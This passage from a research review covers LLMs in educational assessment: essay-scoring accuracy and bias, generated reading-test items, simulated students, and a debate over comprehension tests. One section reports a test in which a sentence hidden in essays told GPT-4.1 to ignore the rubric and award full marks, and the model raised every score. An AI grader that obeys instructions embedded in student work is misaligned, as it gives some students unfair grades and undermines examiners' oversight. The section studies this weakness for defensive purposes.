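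The table compares these values with the agreement between two people on the same collections. Mathew and colleagues tested six GPT and Llama models on two sets from ASAP, the public collection of American pupils' essays. Rangel and Davalos tested 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on ASAP's successor, ASAP 2.0, and cite earlier results for fine-tuned models.

| Essays | Two human raters | Prompted LLMs | Fine-tuned models |
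|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP, opinions on computers, grade 8 | 0.72 | 0.01 to 0.30 | – |
| ASAP, stories about patience, grade 7 | 0.72 | 0.04 to 0.20 | – |
| ASAP 2.0, arguments based on sources, grades 6 to 10 | 0.745 | 0.27 to 0.60 | 0.78 to 0.80 |

The fine-tuned models seem to beat people, but the comparison flatters them if the collection's final scores combine the views of several raters.

### Undergraduate marking at three universities

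School essays on a handful of topics are an easy setting for checking a marker. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, October 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments that staff at Cambridge (133), Manchester Metropolitan (456) and Nottingham (172) had already marked for students' degrees. Each model marked every assignment on the British percentage scale, where 70 or more is a First.

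Corsi and colleagues built 27 prompts by combining three choices, each with three options. The prompt contained no rubric, a short one or the university's full one. It left out the usual spread of marks, stated it, or stated it and included an instruction not to bunch the marks. The researchers told the model to mark directly, to mark criterion by criterion, or to choose a degree class first. They picked the best prompt for each model on 153 assignments and tested it on the other 608. The table shows QWK against the human marks.

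| University | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 0.609 | 0.493 | 0.484 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 0.282 | 0.334 | 0.318 |
| Nottingham | 0.345 | 0.409 | 0.378 |

Of the models tested, GPT-5.4 agreed most closely with the markers at Cambridge and least closely with those at the other two universities, so Nottingham would have chosen the wrong model if it had relied on a trial at Cambridge.

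A prompt's ranking at one university also barely predicted its ranking at another, and each model had a different best prompt. Including the full rubric made Gemini's marks less accurate by 1.26 percentage points on average and hardly affected the other two models, yet Gemini's best prompt at Cambridge contained it. Some of the variation between universities is probably due to chance, because the researchers had only 27 to 87 assignments per university for comparing prompts.

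The average error was 3.1 points higher at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge. The models were most accurate in the low 60s, and Cambridge awards many marks in the 60s, but this explains only about 0.4 points of the gap. Even among assignments that staff had marked in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge.

The cause could be the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking. Each assignment had a single agreed mark, so unreliable staff marking would look the same in these figures as poor machine marking. Corsi and colleagues cite a study of a British psychology degree in which the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units. GPT-5.4's rank correlation with staff at Cambridge, 0.67, falls within that range, but all the models' correlations at the other two universities, between 0.34 and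 0.46, fall below it. A university considering machine marking would therefore need to test it on its own assignments, and again whenever the model changed.

### The newest models

The strongest results for prompted models come from Rangel and Davalos (November 2026), who ran four Claude models on 50 essays from ASAP 2.0. Claude Fable 5.1 reached a QWK of 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, about the same as the 0.745 reported between two human raters on the whole collection. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.613 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.511.

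Fifty essays are too few to show whether the models rate essays better or worse than humans do. The 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85, which includes values clearly below and clearly above the result for human raters. Some of these public essays may also have been in the models' training data.

On a larger sample of 1,000 essays, none of the 18 open-weight models reached 0.70. GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 0.604, and Gemma 4 was statistically tied with it despite having 31 billion parameters to GLM-5.2's 744 billion. Schools that are not allowed to send pupils' writing to an outside company have to rely on open-weight models. Rangel and Davalos's error analysis covers only these 18 models, so it is unclear whether Fable 5.1 makes the same mistakes.

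### Scores bunched in the middle

All 18 avoided the ends of the scale. They gave 97% of the essays a 2, 3 or 4, while human raters gave those marks to 85%. Essays that people had scored 6 received 4.00 on average, and essays scored 1 received 2.15.

University marks showed the same pattern. When staff marked two assignments ten points apart, the models typically put them only 2.5 to 3 points apart. On average, the three models marked work 11.6 points higher than staff did when staff had marked it below 50, and 11.9 points lower when staff had given it a First. Even a perfect marker would show some of this difference, because the highest human marks partly reflect generous marking and the lowest partly reflect harsh marking. But the models' marks also varied less overall, with a standard deviation between 46% and 83% of the human figure, and chance variation in human marking does not explain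 that.

Telling the models to avoid bunching their marks improved none of the three and made Claude slightly less accurate. Bunching would hurt students on the border of a fail or a First, for whom the mark matters most.

### Length, polish and strictness

E-rater's critics complained that it rewarded length. Prompted LLMs often give length less weight than people do. On ASAP 2.0, word count correlated at 0.73 with the human scores and at 0.42 with the median model's scores. That model scored the shortest fifth of the essays about half a point too high and the longest fifth about 0.8 of a point too low. Kucia and colleagues found a similar difference on the same collection, but the reverse on English learners' essays, where Llama's marks followed length more closely than people's did (0.33 against 0.18).

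Mathew and colleagues read the essays on which models and people disagreed most. People had given top marks to well-developed essays with spelling mistakes, while the models took marks off and listed the mistakes in their feedback. On the learners' essays, Llama's grammar marks averaged 1.04 points below the human marks on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama's prompt did not include the writers' ages or first languages, so it could not make allowances as a teacher would.

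In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) ran a small experiment to test the effect of writing style alone. They wrote good answers to 20 essay questions, then reworded each answer with grammar mistakes, in slang, or in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked every version out of 10 and were explicitly told to judge only the content.

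| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Slang | 1.90 | 1.20 |

The same changes had almost no effect on the scores for maths and programming answers. Unlike an equation, though, an argument may become vaguer when written in slang, so some of the lost points could be deserved. The models are also older, but they did let style affect their scores even when told to ignore it.

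Average strictness depends on the model. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (Kundu and Barbosa, 2024) found ChatGPT and Llama harsher than human raters, but other researchers have found LLMs too lenient. Among the 18 models that Rangel and Davalos compared, the average score ranged from 0.49 points below the human score to 0.28 above it. Two versions of DeepSeek V4 differed by about a third of a point.

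### Second-language writers

Gayed's 12,100 essays were split equally among speakers of 11 first languages. Within every band, the fine-tuned model gave higher scores to writers with a European first language than to those with an East Asian one. This gap could be bias, but it could also reflect differences in quality within the bands. The medium band covers marks from 2.5 to 3.5, and the public data do not show where in the band an essay fell. Human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers'. German speakers' medium essays may therefore have been nearer the top of the band, and some may have deserved their higher scores.

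*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that a prompted model's scoring errors for non-native speakers grew when it correctly identified the writer as non-native. By contrast, *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports no bias by language, gender or task on French certification essays on which human raters strongly agreed.

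Models may also have learned the prejudice from people. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), native Japanese speakers rated emails by second-language writers lower than those by native writers, and LLMs did the same, though somewhat less strongly. Making models agree more closely with human raters would not remove a bias that the raters share.

### Instructions hidden in an essay

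A prompted LLM receives the marking instructions and the essay as one text, so a sentence in the essay can work as an instruction. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, using 100 ninth-grade essays from an Estonian trial exam. They added a sentence to the end of each essay telling the grader to disregard the rubric and award full marks.

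GPT-4.1 then gave every essay a higher score. The average gain was 6.43 points out of 27, and the largest was 16. The prompt contained no protection against such tricks, and the researchers tested only one model. They expect a person reviewing the results would catch most attempts.

GPT-4.1 also wrote 20 essays for the twelfth-grade exam and then graded them. It gave 19 of them the full 27 points, but gave students' essays an average of 18.2. No human marked the 20 essays, so they may have been excellent, or the model may favour prose like its own.

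### Misjudged content or a miscalibrated scale

Rangel and Davalos blame calibration (how a model's judgements map onto the marking scale) rather than poor understanding. A model could rank essays correctly and still give the best ones 4 instead of 6. Mathew and colleagues' results show this happens. On the computer essays, Llama 3's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with a human rater's but a QWK of only 0.30, because QWK also penalises marks that are consistently too low or too close together.

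To repair the scale, Rangel and Davalos took 100 essays with human scores and learned where each mark should begin. Their most successful version also used the essay's length. In one run, the formula was

adjusted score = −6.91 + 0.57 × (average score from three LLMs) + 1.39 × ln(number of words)

All three models gave a 3 to a 610-word essay whose calculated score was about 3.7. That score fell between the boundaries for a 4 (3.43) and a 5 (4.08), so the essay's mark rose to 4. The human rater had given it a 5.

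| Method | QWK on the remaining essays |
|---|---|
| Best single LLM, unadjusted | 0.575 |
| Three LLMs, new boundaries | 0.621 |
| Essay length alone, new boundaries | 0.688 |
| Three LLMs and essay length, new boundaries | 0.758 |

The last row matches human agreement, but it does not show that calibration was the whole problem. New boundaries alone, which correct strictness and bunching, brought the LLMs only to 0.621. Most of the improvement came from using essay length, which changes the order of the essays as well as the scale. Perhaps human raters reward length for its own sake, and the formula reproduces that bias. Or perhaps longer essays develop their arguments better and the models give too little credit for it, which would be a failure to judge content. Either explanation fits the scores. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length in decisions that matter to students.

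Trait scores suggest that recalibration cannot remove some errors. Llama marked grammar too low so consistently that five essays were usually enough to detect the bias, and a school could correct much of it by adding a constant. On another collection of learners' essays, the same model's content marks were only 0.18 points too high on average, so subtracting a constant would correct little, yet their QWK was 0.391. Either the model marked some essays too high and others too low, or the human scores were unreliable, which is possible because Kucia and colleagues had only one reference score for each essay.

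Mathew and colleagues report the most direct sign that models misjudge content. Many of the essays that people marked very low were readable but short, with little support for their claims. The models often gave these essays somewhat higher scores, with comments that they addressed the question. A grader that gives credit for being on topic when the reasoning is thin is not applying the full rubric.

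High agreement with human raters on ordinary essays cannot show whether a model detects irony, a false fact or an irrelevant paragraph, just as it cannot show whether a model detects nonsense. A proper test would reverse the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues by keeping an essay's style fixed, changing one fact or adding a paragraph on another subject, and checking whether the model's mark fell by as much as a human rater's. Fine-tuning on human marks would not necessarily enable a model to detect these things, because a model can match the marks of ordinary essays using other clues, as e-rater did.

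### Inconsistent human raters

Defenders of machine scoring reply that human marking is a poor standard. In Estonia, two raters independently mark each twelfth-grade essay, and a third reads it if their marks differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of 7,672 essays needed a third rater, up from 5.5% the year before. Of the 96 students who appealed in 2024, 60% received a higher score, though students who appeal are likely to be those with the best case.

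In the Estonian trial exam, the two best models' totals fell within the human range for 67% and 68% of the ninth-grade essays. For the twelfth-grade essays, the figures were between 36% and 55%. The range is generous because Karjus and colleagues summed the lower and higher human marks separately across nine criteria, which can make it wider than the gap between the two raters' totals. On the French certification essays, automated systems outperformed human raters on every measure.

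The reply is right that some of the low agreement is the raters' fault, but that doesn't explain why a model follows an instruction hidden in an essay or marks down slang after being told not to. LLMs mark very consistently. When Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, the reliability of its marks was between 0.97 and 1.00. This consistency protects students from a marker's bad day, but it also means that a model repeats the same bias for every student it marks.

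A second human marker can correct some of the first one's errors, but a second LLM may be less useful. The three models in the university study all differed from the human mark in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent. Averaging their marks did not reliably beat the best single model. Some of the shared differences may have been due to mistakes by the staff. Karjus and colleagues recommend that people keep responsibility for the final mark, and the EU's AI Act classes exam scoring as high-risk and requires human oversight.

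## Writing reading-test questions

Writing a reading test, unlike marking an essay, requires predicting how readers will answer, including the wrong answers they will give. Experts now accept LLM-written questions about as often as human-written ones, but there is much less evidence that LLMs can predict the mistakes weak readers will make.

### What a good item needs

*From Model to Classroom* (Leite, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, 2025) includes a generated question about a Portuguese children's story. In the passage, a little pink elephant has a "strange sensation" when he sees a white flower wilting and then, distressed, calls his companions. The question is "How did the elephant feel when he saw the flower wither?" and the options are relaxed, distressed, happy and indifferent.

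The item has only one defensible answer, "distressed", but its distractors are poor. A child who misunderstood the passage would be unlikely to think the elephant was happy, and a child who had read only the question could guess that a dying flower is bad news. "Curious" would be a better distractor, because it could tempt a child who stopped at the strange sensation and missed what came next.

But a tempting distractor is often nearly right. If the story had never mentioned distress, "curious" would also have been defensible, and the item would have been unusable.

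A question also has to test the intended skill. If a text describes a character as "distressed", a question about how the character feels doesn't test inference, because a child can simply find that word in the text. A teacher would learn little from the answers about which pupils have trouble with unstated feelings.

### Difficulty and discrimination in numbers

Test developers often estimate an item's discrimination from test takers' answers with the two-parameter model, which gives the probability P that a person answers the item correctly:

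P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, on a scale where the average test taker is usually at 0. b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination. When θ equals b, P is one half, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a person has an even chance of getting it right.

Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1.5. For a weak reader with an ability of −1, a(θ − b) is 1.5 × (−1.5) = −2.25, so P is 1/(1 + e^2.25), or about 10%. For a strong reader with an ability of 2, a(θ − b) is 2.25 and P is about 90%. The table compares this item with an equally difficult one that has a discrimination of only 0.4.

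| Reader's ability (θ) | Chance of a right answer, a = 1.5 | Chance of a right answer, a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 65% |

The strong reader is more than nine times as likely as the weak one to get the item with a = 1.5 right, but less than twice as likely to get the other right. Half of the readers of middle ability miss each item, so the items' difficulty does not show this difference.

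The two-parameter model leaves out guessing. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, use a version with a third parameter, c, the chance of getting an item right by guessing:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With four equally tempting options, c is 0.25, and the weak reader's chance of answering the item with a = 1.5 correctly rises from 10% to 32%. If anyone can rule out two of the distractors, c is 0.5 and the weak reader's chance rises to 55%, while the strong reader's rises only from 90% to 95%. Poor distractors therefore reduce the gap between strong and weak readers even when the question itself is good.

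Many researchers use simpler measures. They measure an item's difficulty by the share of wrong answers, and its discrimination by either the correlation between getting the item right and the total score or the gap in success rate between the highest and lowest scorers.

### Inference questions from GPT-4o

In *Automatic Generation of Inference Making Questions for Reading Comprehension Assessments*, Ma, Flor and Wang (2025) tested whether an LLM can write questions for a chosen skill. They worked on a diagnostic test for American pupils in grades 3 to 12, originally developed at ETS, which needs a steady supply of new items. They gave GPT-4o ten passages adapted from Simple English Wikipedia, instructions for three types of inference, and sample questions they had written. The table shows how often GPT-4o produced the requested type of inference question with the most successful of their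 four prompts.

| Type requested | What the reader has to do | Example | Questions of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | Add everyday knowledge to the text | Work out that "white pizza" gets its name from having no tomato sauce | 60.0% |
| Pronominal bridging | Follow a pronoun back to another sentence | Work out that "that", the first kind of public transport, means ships | 53.3% |
| Text-connecting | Link two statements through a shared phrase | Work out that buses help the environment because fewer cars pollute less | 24.1% |

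GPT-4o wrote 357 questions across all four prompts. The three researchers, experts in reading assessment, judged 93.8% of them fit for use, meaning the key was correct, the distractors were clearly wrong and the content suited the age group. But only 42.6% tested the requested type of inference. Even with the most successful prompt, about a third of the questions asked for facts stated in the text and required little inference.

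One rejected question asked where people can buy doughnuts. The passage named doughnut shops, bakeries and grocery stores, and the options were a coffee shop, a doughnut shop, a restaurant and a candy store. Many coffee shops sell doughnuts, so more than one option was defensible.

Expert approval is useful, but it does not guarantee a good question. The experts also approved a question about which organisms play a crucial role in removing carbon dioxide from the air. The options were animals, bacteria, plants and fossil fuels. The key is "plants", but some bacteria also photosynthesise, so a well-informed pupil could defend "bacteria". Fossil fuels are not organisms, so that option will tempt few pupils.

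Although GPT-4o often missed the requested type, the overall mix of types closely resembled that of the test's existing bank of 192 expert-written questions. About half of the questions in that bank also test something other than these inferences. A developer who wants a general reading test could therefore use most of GPT-4o's questions after checking them. For a diagnostic test, a person would also have to sort the questions by type, because a text-connecting score doesn't measure that skill if three-quarters of its questions test something else.

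Some of the mismatch may be due to the categories. In the first round, the raters agreed on the type of inference only about 70% of the time. Agreement rose after each reconsidered the questions on which the other two differed from them. The raters had also found it hard to write text-connecting questions themselves. Ma and colleagues did not judge any human-written questions by the same rules or try the generated ones on pupils.

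### Generated items in Portuguese classrooms

Leite and colleagues chose 12 stories that Portugal's National Reading Plan recommends for pupils in the second to fourth years of school, and collected the questions that a large educational publisher had published with them. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 wrote new questions for the same stories. In a third method, a small model wrote the question and Gemma 2 added the answer options.

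Eighteen experts, mostly teachers and staff of the publisher, then reviewed 45 items from each source without knowing who or what had written them. Three experts judged each item, and the majority decided whether to accept it. The researchers gave the accepted items to 284 pupils in 14 classes, so that about 45 pupils answered each one.

| Source of the items | Accepted by the experts | Accepted items in which pupils chose every distractor at least once |
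|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 33 of 45 | 19 of 33 (57.6%) |
| GPT-4o | 33 of 45 | 15 of 33 (45.5%) |
| Gemma 2 | 33 of 45 | 17 of 33 (51.5%) |
| Small model and Gemma 2 | 25 of 45 | 9 of 25 (36.0%) |

The experts accepted equal numbers of items from the human authors, from GPT-4o and from Gemma 2, and found similar faults in the rest. They rejected a human-written question, "What does the story tell?", as too vague. They also rejected a generated question that asked why a mother was angry with her eldest daughter, although she never was in the story.

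Leite and colleagues conclude from the last column that pupils engaged more with the human-written distractors. That result is expected, but the evidence for it is weak. The human writers and GPT-4o differ by only four items, which could easily be due to chance. The items were also easy, with pupils getting even the human-written ones wrong only 23% of the time. With about ten wrong answers per item spread over three distractors, some decent distractors will have gone unchosen by chance.

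The human-written items also had the highest average discrimination, measured as the gap between the success rates of the best and worst scorers, at 0.414. The two-model method had the lowest, at 0.336. The differences in difficulty and discrimination were not statistically significant. This evidence suggests that the 2024 models were already close to a publisher's writers at producing reading tests for young children, provided that people filtered the output first.

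### Asking models to take the test

Trying out test questions on hundreds or thousands of people is slow and expensive. If LLMs answered as pupils do, test developers could find the weak questions without these trials.

Säuberli and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models on reading, history and economics questions from American national tests and on Cambridge reading questions for learners of English. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of test takers who chose it. Large models put almost all the probability on one answer, so before comparing them, the researchers spread out each model's probabilities to match the human answers as closely as possible.

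The researchers compared the result with a crude rule that gives the right answer the same probability on every question and splits the rest equally among the distractors. Only a few very large models beat this rule significantly, and only on the easiest Cambridge questions. The models were good at finding the right answer, but their probabilities did not predict well which wrong answer people would choose. These results are a best case, because the researchers adjusted the models on the same answers they used for the test.

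Telling a model to play a weak student does not make it answer much like one. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had more than 20 models answer questions with and without such a role. GPT-5 got 95.8% of the Cambridge reading questions right with no role and 95.7% as a weak student. The researchers call this the "curse of knowledge", since a model that can answer a question correctly still does so when told to play a weak student.

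They also asked the models how hard each question would be for people. GPT-5's estimates for the Cambridge questions correlated at 0.36 with the real difficulty. The correlation rose to 0.52 when the researchers averaged its estimates over several roles. They attribute the increase to reduced noise.

### Predicting which items separate readers

Discrimination is even harder to estimate than difficulty. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, June 2026) tested 42 models on 793 Cambridge reading items whose real discrimination was known from trials with people.

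The researchers first gave each model the passage, the question, the options and the key, and asked for the item's discrimination. They repeated this with the model in the role of a low, medium or high scorer, which made 168 combinations of model and prompt. Among items at the same language level, the median correlation between the models' estimates and the real figures was 0.012, which is practically zero. The highest was 0.172, but it is inflated because the researchers picked it out of 168 after seeing the results.

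They then had the models answer the questions without the key and treated each of the 168 combinations as one candidate. For every item, they calculated whether the candidates who got it right also did well on the other items at that level. The results correlated at 0.231 with the real discrimination.

Almost all of that came from differences between strong and weak models. Among the four versions of a single model, the average correlation was −0.006. Only eight of the 42 models improved from the low role to the medium one and again from the medium to the high, and on average models scored just 0.56 percentage points higher in the high role than in the low one.

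The method could still help a test maker decide which items to review first. If staff had time to review a fifth of the items, it would flag 41% of those with poor discrimination, about twice as many as random selection. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) also reports that models judge difficulty reasonably well but are notably worse at identifying items that discriminate well.

These results don't show that people would do better, because Chen and colleagues did not ask experienced item writers to make the same predictions. Even an item's difficulty, measured on human candidates, predicted its discrimination with a correlation of only 0.246. In the Portuguese schools, the experts' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the pupils' results. GPT-4o's ratings were informative there, since pupils got 31% of the items it rated harder wrong, and 13% of those it rated easier. Test makers try out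 their items on people because neither experts nor models can reliably tell in advance which ones will work.

### Why distractors are hard to write

To come up with "curious" as a wrong answer to the elephant question, a writer has to imagine a child who reads about the strange sensation and stops there. An LLM has the whole passage in its input and does not make that mistake. Telling it to act as a weak reader does not make it skip a sentence.

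Chen and colleagues compared simulated and real candidates on 502 items. The share of simulated candidates who chose each distractor correlated at 0.315 with the share of real candidates who chose it. The correlation was only 0.086 for how much more each distractor attracted weak candidates than strong ones. The models therefore gave some indication of which wrong answers look plausible, but very little of which candidates would choose them.

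Human authors don't misread the story either, but a teacher who has watched hundreds of children misread stories can remember their mistakes without having to make them. A model's training text probably contains far fewer records of pupils' wrong answers, with the reasoning behind them, than correct explanations. If so, the model lacks knowledge of readers, which is a different problem from missing the nuances of the passage.

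If that is right, models that know less or that have more information about mistakes should do better. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) found that open models that are weaker at mathematics often simulate struggling students better than stronger ones. But Säuberli and colleagues found that, in their three subjects, smaller models were no better at predicting which distractors would attract people.

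Making the mistake explicit seems more promising. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), the method infers a misconception, works out the answer a student who held it would give, and checks that the two are consistent. About 37% of the resulting distractors matched those in the original questions, up from 23% without these steps. A distractor that doesn't match may still be good, so both figures understate quality.

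*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) reports that distractors from several LLMs were similar to each other but generally unlike those written by humans. Switching to another model may therefore add little variety.

### Quality judged by a model

Developers increasingly use a second model call to check what the first one wrote. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes CLAIM, a system in which the model drafts an item and then looks for flaws in it as a hostile reviewer. The system also collects criticism of earlier items and adds the relevant points to later prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 9,074 English items for grades 1 to 12 in this way, and a commercial LLM-based evaluator passed 97.8% of them.

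The researchers then checked the evaluator by giving a sample of items to three other models, which were not shown its verdicts. All of the judges accepted at least 96 of the 100 multiple-choice items. Of the 100 fill-in-the-blank items, the commercial evaluator had accepted 96, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 67, GPT-5.1 87 and Qwen3 99. The most common problem Gemini and GPT-5.1 reported was that the answer key left out acceptable answers. On the overall decision to accept or reject, agreement with the commercial evaluator was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of about 0.13) after the researchers adjusted for how rare rejections were. The 97.8% is therefore a pass rate with one evaluator, as the researchers say, and no student had answered the items.

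A model's rating can also favour the wrong items. An (2026), in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, had two LLMs write SAT mathematics questions and then rate both these and the official questions from 1 to 5. The Gemini judge gave the official questions an average of 4.80 and Gemini's own 4.89. An suggests that the generated questions may simply have matched the style the judges prefer. On individual criteria, the generated questions still differed from the official ones in depth of skill and in how well their difficulty matched the label.

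*AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, October 2026) reviews 14 reports on automated checking. One 2024 tool, SAQUET, checked items for 19 kinds of flaw and was right in 94.1% of its decisions. But most items have few of these flaws, and Moore and Diana calculated that a program that never reported a flaw would have been right 93.1% of the time.

SAQUET's accuracy varied widely from flaw to flaw. The F1 score is 1 for a checker that finds every case of a flaw without false alarms, and 0 for one that finds none. SAQUET scored between 0.91 and 1.00, depending on the subject, for the option "none of the above", which a program can find by matching words. For items with more than one correct answer, it scored between 0.00 and 0.46. Finding a second defensible answer depends on the content, and SAQUET was least reliable on this flaw, where a mistake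 would be most unfair to the test taker.

When LLMs revised questions from one collection to remove flaws, an automated checker found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised items. Moore and Diana therefore treat detecting a flaw, improving the item and improving the measurement as separate achievements, each needing its own evidence. A rewritten question might be clearer but no better at distinguishing strong readers from weak ones.

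### Quality measured on readers

*Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation* (Tian, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes ReQUESTA, a system from Arizona State University that has been tested in that way. One model call picks out the main facts and possible inferences in a passage. Other calls, each with its own instructions, write questions about stated facts, inferences or the main idea. A further call checks every item and sends failures back with suggestions. LLM-written items often have one option that is much longer than the rest, which can draw attention to it, so a separate module shortens such options.

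The researchers used GPT-5 to generate 200 questions on 20 textbook passages, 100 with ReQUESTA and 100 with a single simple prompt. They had 572 American adults each read three passages and answer five questions on each. The ReQUESTA questions were harder and better at separating stronger readers from weaker ones, and success on them was more closely related to overall reading scores. Experts also rated their wrong answer choices more plausible, especially for inference questions.

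The model was the same, so the difference came from how the researchers used it. But the simple prompt contained no advice on writing distractors, so a well-written single prompt might have closed some of the gap. The test is evidence that planning and review improve generated questions, but it included no human-written questions, so it does not show whether the generated ones match those of experienced authors.

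Test makers have begun using generated items without waiting for that comparison. Chen, Lin and colleagues note that the Duolingo English Test already uses items generated by transformers, the type of network behind LLMs. The ETS project planned for experts to review GPT-4o's items and then for pupils to answer them before any were added to the test. This way, the LLM saves writing time, and pupils' answers can still reveal a distractor that nobody chooses or a question that strong readers get wrong.

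## Short comprehension questions: the Dentella study and its reanalysis

In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (*Scientific Reports*, November 2024), Dentella, Günther and colleagues asked people and seven language models yes-or-no questions about texts of one or two short sentences. This format removed most of the errors that come from overlooked sentences, badly written options or gaps in general knowledge. They reported that the models as a group did no better than guessing, while people were right about nine times in ten. Those models are now old, and newer ones have answered every question correctly.

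### Forty questions about who did what

Each text in the test names three or five people, joins its statements with "and", uses common verbs such as "hug" and "kiss", and contains no negations. The expected answer is "yes" for half of the 40 questions and "no" for the other half.

One text is "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary." The question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. The answer is yes, because the second clause is passive and the person named last did the deceiving. A reader who went by word order alone would think Lucy deceived Mary. The first clause makes this mistake easier, because there Mary is the one deceived.

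The questions with "no" as the expected answer are less clear-cut. One asks whether Molly was kissed, after the sentence "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly." The only kiss in the text is the one Molly gave Donna, so the expected answer is no. But the text does not rule out other kisses, so answering "no" assumes that it includes every kiss. Someone who answers "yes" may have assumed that Donna kissed Molly back, and Dentella and colleagues acknowledge that some people understand "kiss" this way.

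They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Falcon, Mixtral and Google's Bard in December 2023, and Google's Gemini in February 2024. Each model answered every question three times with no length limit and three more times under an instruction to answer in one word. For comparison, 400 native speakers of English each answered 20 of the questions three times, half of them under the one-word instruction. The speakers saw the text and the question on the screen together.

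### Accuracy and stability

Dentella and colleagues measured accuracy, the share of answers that matched the expected one, and stability, the share of questions that got the same answer all three times. Tossing a coin would give a stability of one quarter on average.

GPT-4 was the most accurate model, at 83%. Llama 2 and Falcon both reached 66%, and Bard did worse than guessing. Falcon was stable on 83% of the questions, Gemini on 80% and Bard on 66%, but Gemini's stable answers were often wrong.

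The table shows the researchers' regression results as percentages for a typical question and a typical person or model. These percentages differ somewhat from plain averages, such as the 90% average for people's accuracy.

| Instruction | People, accuracy | Models, accuracy | People, stability | Models, stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any length | 96% | 44% | 91% | 71% |
| One word | 95% | 69% | 90% | 80% |

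The models did much better when told to answer briefly, but this instruction made almost no difference to people. GPT-4 also came closer to the human figure than the average over seven models suggests. Dentella and colleagues anticipated this objection and compared GPT-4 with the best human participants, 51 of whom made no mistakes. But the other 349 participants made mistakes, so this comparison shows only that GPT-4 was not perfect.

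Some of the models' errors are hard to excuse. One text says "Franck read to himself and John read to himself, Anthony and Franck." The question was whether Franck was read to, and the answer is plainly yes. Gemini replied at length that it could not tell, suggesting that Franck might only have been in the room and that it would help to know what John was reading.

Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lack a real understanding of language. They suggest this may be because the models have no mechanism for building a sentence's meaning from its words and grammar.

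### Reading the text once or twice

Four researchers, including the Princeton linguist Adele Goldberg, disputed this conclusion. The first version of their reanalysis came out in May 2025 (Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*), and the journal *Open Mind* published a fuller version in March 2026 (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better*).

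They argue that the human score was too high because people could look back at the text after reading the question. Listeners usually get one chance to understand a sentence, and readers tend to go back only when they have failed to understand. They therefore gave the same questions to 120 new participants. Half saw the text and question together, as before, and the other half saw the question only after the text had disappeared.

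| Who answered, in one word | Expected answers |
|---|---|
| People, text still visible | 85.2% |
| People, text gone | 73.0% |
| Falcon | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | 100% |

People who could not look back scored below GPT-4 and Falcon, though Falcon's lead of three points on 40 questions could easily be due to chance. People who could look back still beat all the older models.

Even these people scored about five points lower than those in the original experiment. Rakshit and colleagues attribute this to two very easy attention checks, such as whether a red door is red, which they say Dentella's team counted towards accuracy. This does not explain the gap, because Dentella and colleagues state that they left the checks out, and including them would have raised accuracy only from 85.2% to about 86%, since they made up 5% of the trials. The original participants answered each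 question three times, which may have helped them.

Whether people should be allowed to look back at the text depends on what the comparison is for. An LLM has the whole text available while it answers, so letting people reread makes the conditions more alike. Anyone studying how people understand speech would prefer the version without rereading. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) replied that hiding the text gives models "a possibly unfair advantage", because it adds a human memory limit that models do not share. They also argued that a lower human score is no evidence that the models know more about language. Two of them, Evelina Leivada and Fritz Günther, had worked on the original paper. Both points are sound, but they matter only for the older models, because o1-mini and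 GPT-5 beat people in both conditions.

### Reasonable inferences marked as errors

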